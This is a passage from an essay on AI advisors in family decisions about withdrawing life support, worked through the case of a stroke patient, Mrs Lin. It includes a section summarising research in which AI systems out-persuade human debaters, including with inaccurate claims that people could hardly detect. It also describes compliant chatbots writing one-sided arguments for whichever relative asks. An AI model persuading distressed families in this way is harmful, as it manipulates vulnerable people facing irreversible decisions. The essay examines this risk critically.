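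The advisor should also ask early on whom the patient wanted to decide and how much freedom she meant that person to have, because the answers determine how much the rest of the evidence binds the decision-maker. When the advisor gives a probability, it should identify the item in the record that affects the probability most. For the Lins, this would be the remark about machines, and the advisor could show the probability with and without it.

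If the relatives still disagree, the advisor should refer them to a named person at the hospital, such as the ethics consultant on call, and give that person the record rather than settle the dispute itself. A mediator can notice, for example, that a son stops talking whenever his uncle enters the room, and can take responsibility for a recommendation in a way that software can't. The advisor should make the referral promptly, because a long chat with a distressed relative may delay the meeting the family needs.

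### Whose agent it is

Companies build general chatbots to help whoever is typing. When that is Mrs Lin's son, his mother is only someone he describes. If he asks for help persuading his sister that their mother's treatment should continue, a compliant chatbot will write him a moving message, and it will also write one for his sister if she asks for help arguing the other side.

AI systems are now very good at persuasion. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI systems and people tried to change Britons' views on political issues in written conversations. The AI systems, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 (since replaced by newer models), moved opinion 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale than elite competitive debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and prepared for hours. Among people who began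 by opposing a position, 48% supported it after talking with AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with a human. In a separate experiment, people could donate to charity from a £1 bonus. Claude Opus 4.6 increased the amount they gave by 21 pence, while professional fundraisers increased it by 7 pence.

The advantage seems to come from the quantity of information. The AI systems wrote 294 words per reply, while the debaters wrote 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and people could hardly tell which conversations contained more inaccurate ones. A sister who receives eight paragraphs about stroke recovery at two in the morning would struggle to check them.

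The effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people whom the researchers contacted again five to ten months later. This is reassuring for political opinions, but a family that stops a ventilator the day after a persuasive conversation can't undo the decision if the argument seems weaker months later.

The experiments involved strangers and systems instructed to persuade, so they don't show that an ordinary chatbot would sway a family by accident. But in a trial of resuscitation advice, Yu and colleagues found that AI can influence seriously ill patients about as much as a clinician can. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI's advantage was larger among people who knew less about the issue, and most relatives know little about ventilators.

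A developer could design the advisor to argue for the patient against her family, but it would have only the information that others type in, and a son who feels that a machine has taken his sister's side will stop using it. A hospital's own advisor has another problem, since the hospital has a financial interest in how long the patient stays. The surrogates whom Howard and colleagues interviewed were right to worry about that, and families should at least know who runs the system and who pays for it.

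The advisor should probably serve the son in his role as surrogate, which exists for his mother's sake and does not entitle him to the outcome he prefers. It can then help him fully with his own needs, such as understanding a brain scan or getting through the night. When he asks about the decision, it should help him work out what his mother would want and ask whether anyone else in the family remembers something different. If he wants to write to his sister, it can help him explain what he remembers and why he thinks their mother would choose to continue treatment. The message should not leave out what his sister heard or suggest that she wants their mother dead.

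### Letting AI do more, and less

The best argument for giving AI a larger role is that people often neglect theirs. Staff at the Californian hospitals had asked about the patient's values in fewer than half of cases, and software can ask every time, at any hour and in the family's language. Relatives who would never contradict an elder brother aloud might type what they know. Many hospitals also have no ethics consultant at the weekend. But training fixed the problem in California, so AI should be compared with trained staff as well as with staff who don't ask.

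Some patients may want AI to do more than collect evidence. A woman who expects her children to quarrel might rather be bound by a model's prediction of what she would choose than let either of them decide. According to Howard and colleagues, earlier studies suggest that most patients care more about getting the treatment they would choose than about sparing their relatives stress, while surrogates think they should control how a predictor is used. If the patient may give the decision to a friend her children dislike, she should probably also be allowed to tell her children to follow a model. A doctor should make sure she knows how often the model is wrong and that its developer may change it before she needs it. If she has had those warnings, her instruction deserves the same respect as her other choices about who decides.

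The argument for having AI do less is that predictions can displace the conversations good decisions depend on. Relatives who are shown a number may stop trying to remember what the patient said. A family may find a decision easier to live with if they reach it together, even if it is no more accurate, and the survey ratings suggest that people want to decide this way. No validated predictor exists yet. For now, it makes sense to use AI generously for asking questions, translating and keeping the record, and to leave the recommendation to people unless the patient has knowingly asked for something else.

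### A course for Mrs Lin

Suppose Mrs Lin is in an American hospital, five days after her stroke, and her doctors can't yet tell whether she will wake. Her remark about machines is too ambiguous to be a clear refusal, and her remark about her son probably did delegate the decision to him, though informally. The best course is to continue the ventilator for two more weeks and then have her son decide, taking her daughter's evidence into account.

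The doctor who heard "my son will decide" should first write down what he remembers of that conversation. A mediator should then see each child alone, ask what their mother said, and ask the son what she would say if she woke. At a joint meeting, the mediator reads out both accounts and the doctors describe the best, worst and most likely outcomes. The family and the doctors agree on signs of improvement, such as following a simple instruction or breathing for some hours without the ventilator. They also need to agree on what to do if her heart stops in the meantime, because otherwise staff will follow the hospital's routine.

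If she improves, treatment continues, and the doctors ask her what she wants as soon as she can answer. If she improves only slightly, they set one more date, since recovery from a stroke is slow. If she doesn't improve and they expect her to remain unconscious on the ventilator, they should recommend stopping. Her remark about machines most plausibly covers this situation, and her son has authority but, so far, no evidence that she would want to live this way. Stopping by mistake would also harm her less now than on the fifth day, so her doctors need less certainty.

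Several discoveries would change this advice.

| If it turns out that | Then |
|---|---|
| She clearly told others, or wrote, that she would refuse even a short time on a ventilator | Stop now, without a trial |
| She told her doctor that her son should do what he thinks right, whatever she had said before | Her son may depart from her remark about machines, if he can explain why |
| Her son remembers her saying that she would accept almost anything to see a grandchild married | Extend the trial, because there is now evidence on both sides |
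| Her doctors are already confident that she will never wake | Skip the trial, but allow a few days for the family to gather |
| Her doctors expect her to go home | Continue, because the remark probably didn't concern a short stay |
| The law where she is forbids withdrawing a ventilator | Decide instead which further treatments to start |

After two weeks without improvement, her son may still want to continue. If he can justify that choice by how she lived, and her doctor's memory suggests that she delegated decisions broadly, the doctors should accept it and set another date. If he agrees that she would refuse but can't bear to stop, they should give him a few days, make sure he has company, and tell him plainly that they recommend stopping because of what his mother said. If he still refuses, the case should go to the ethics committee and, if that fails, to a court. The hospital should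 check the local law well before then, because her two children may have equal legal standing regardless of what she told her doctor.
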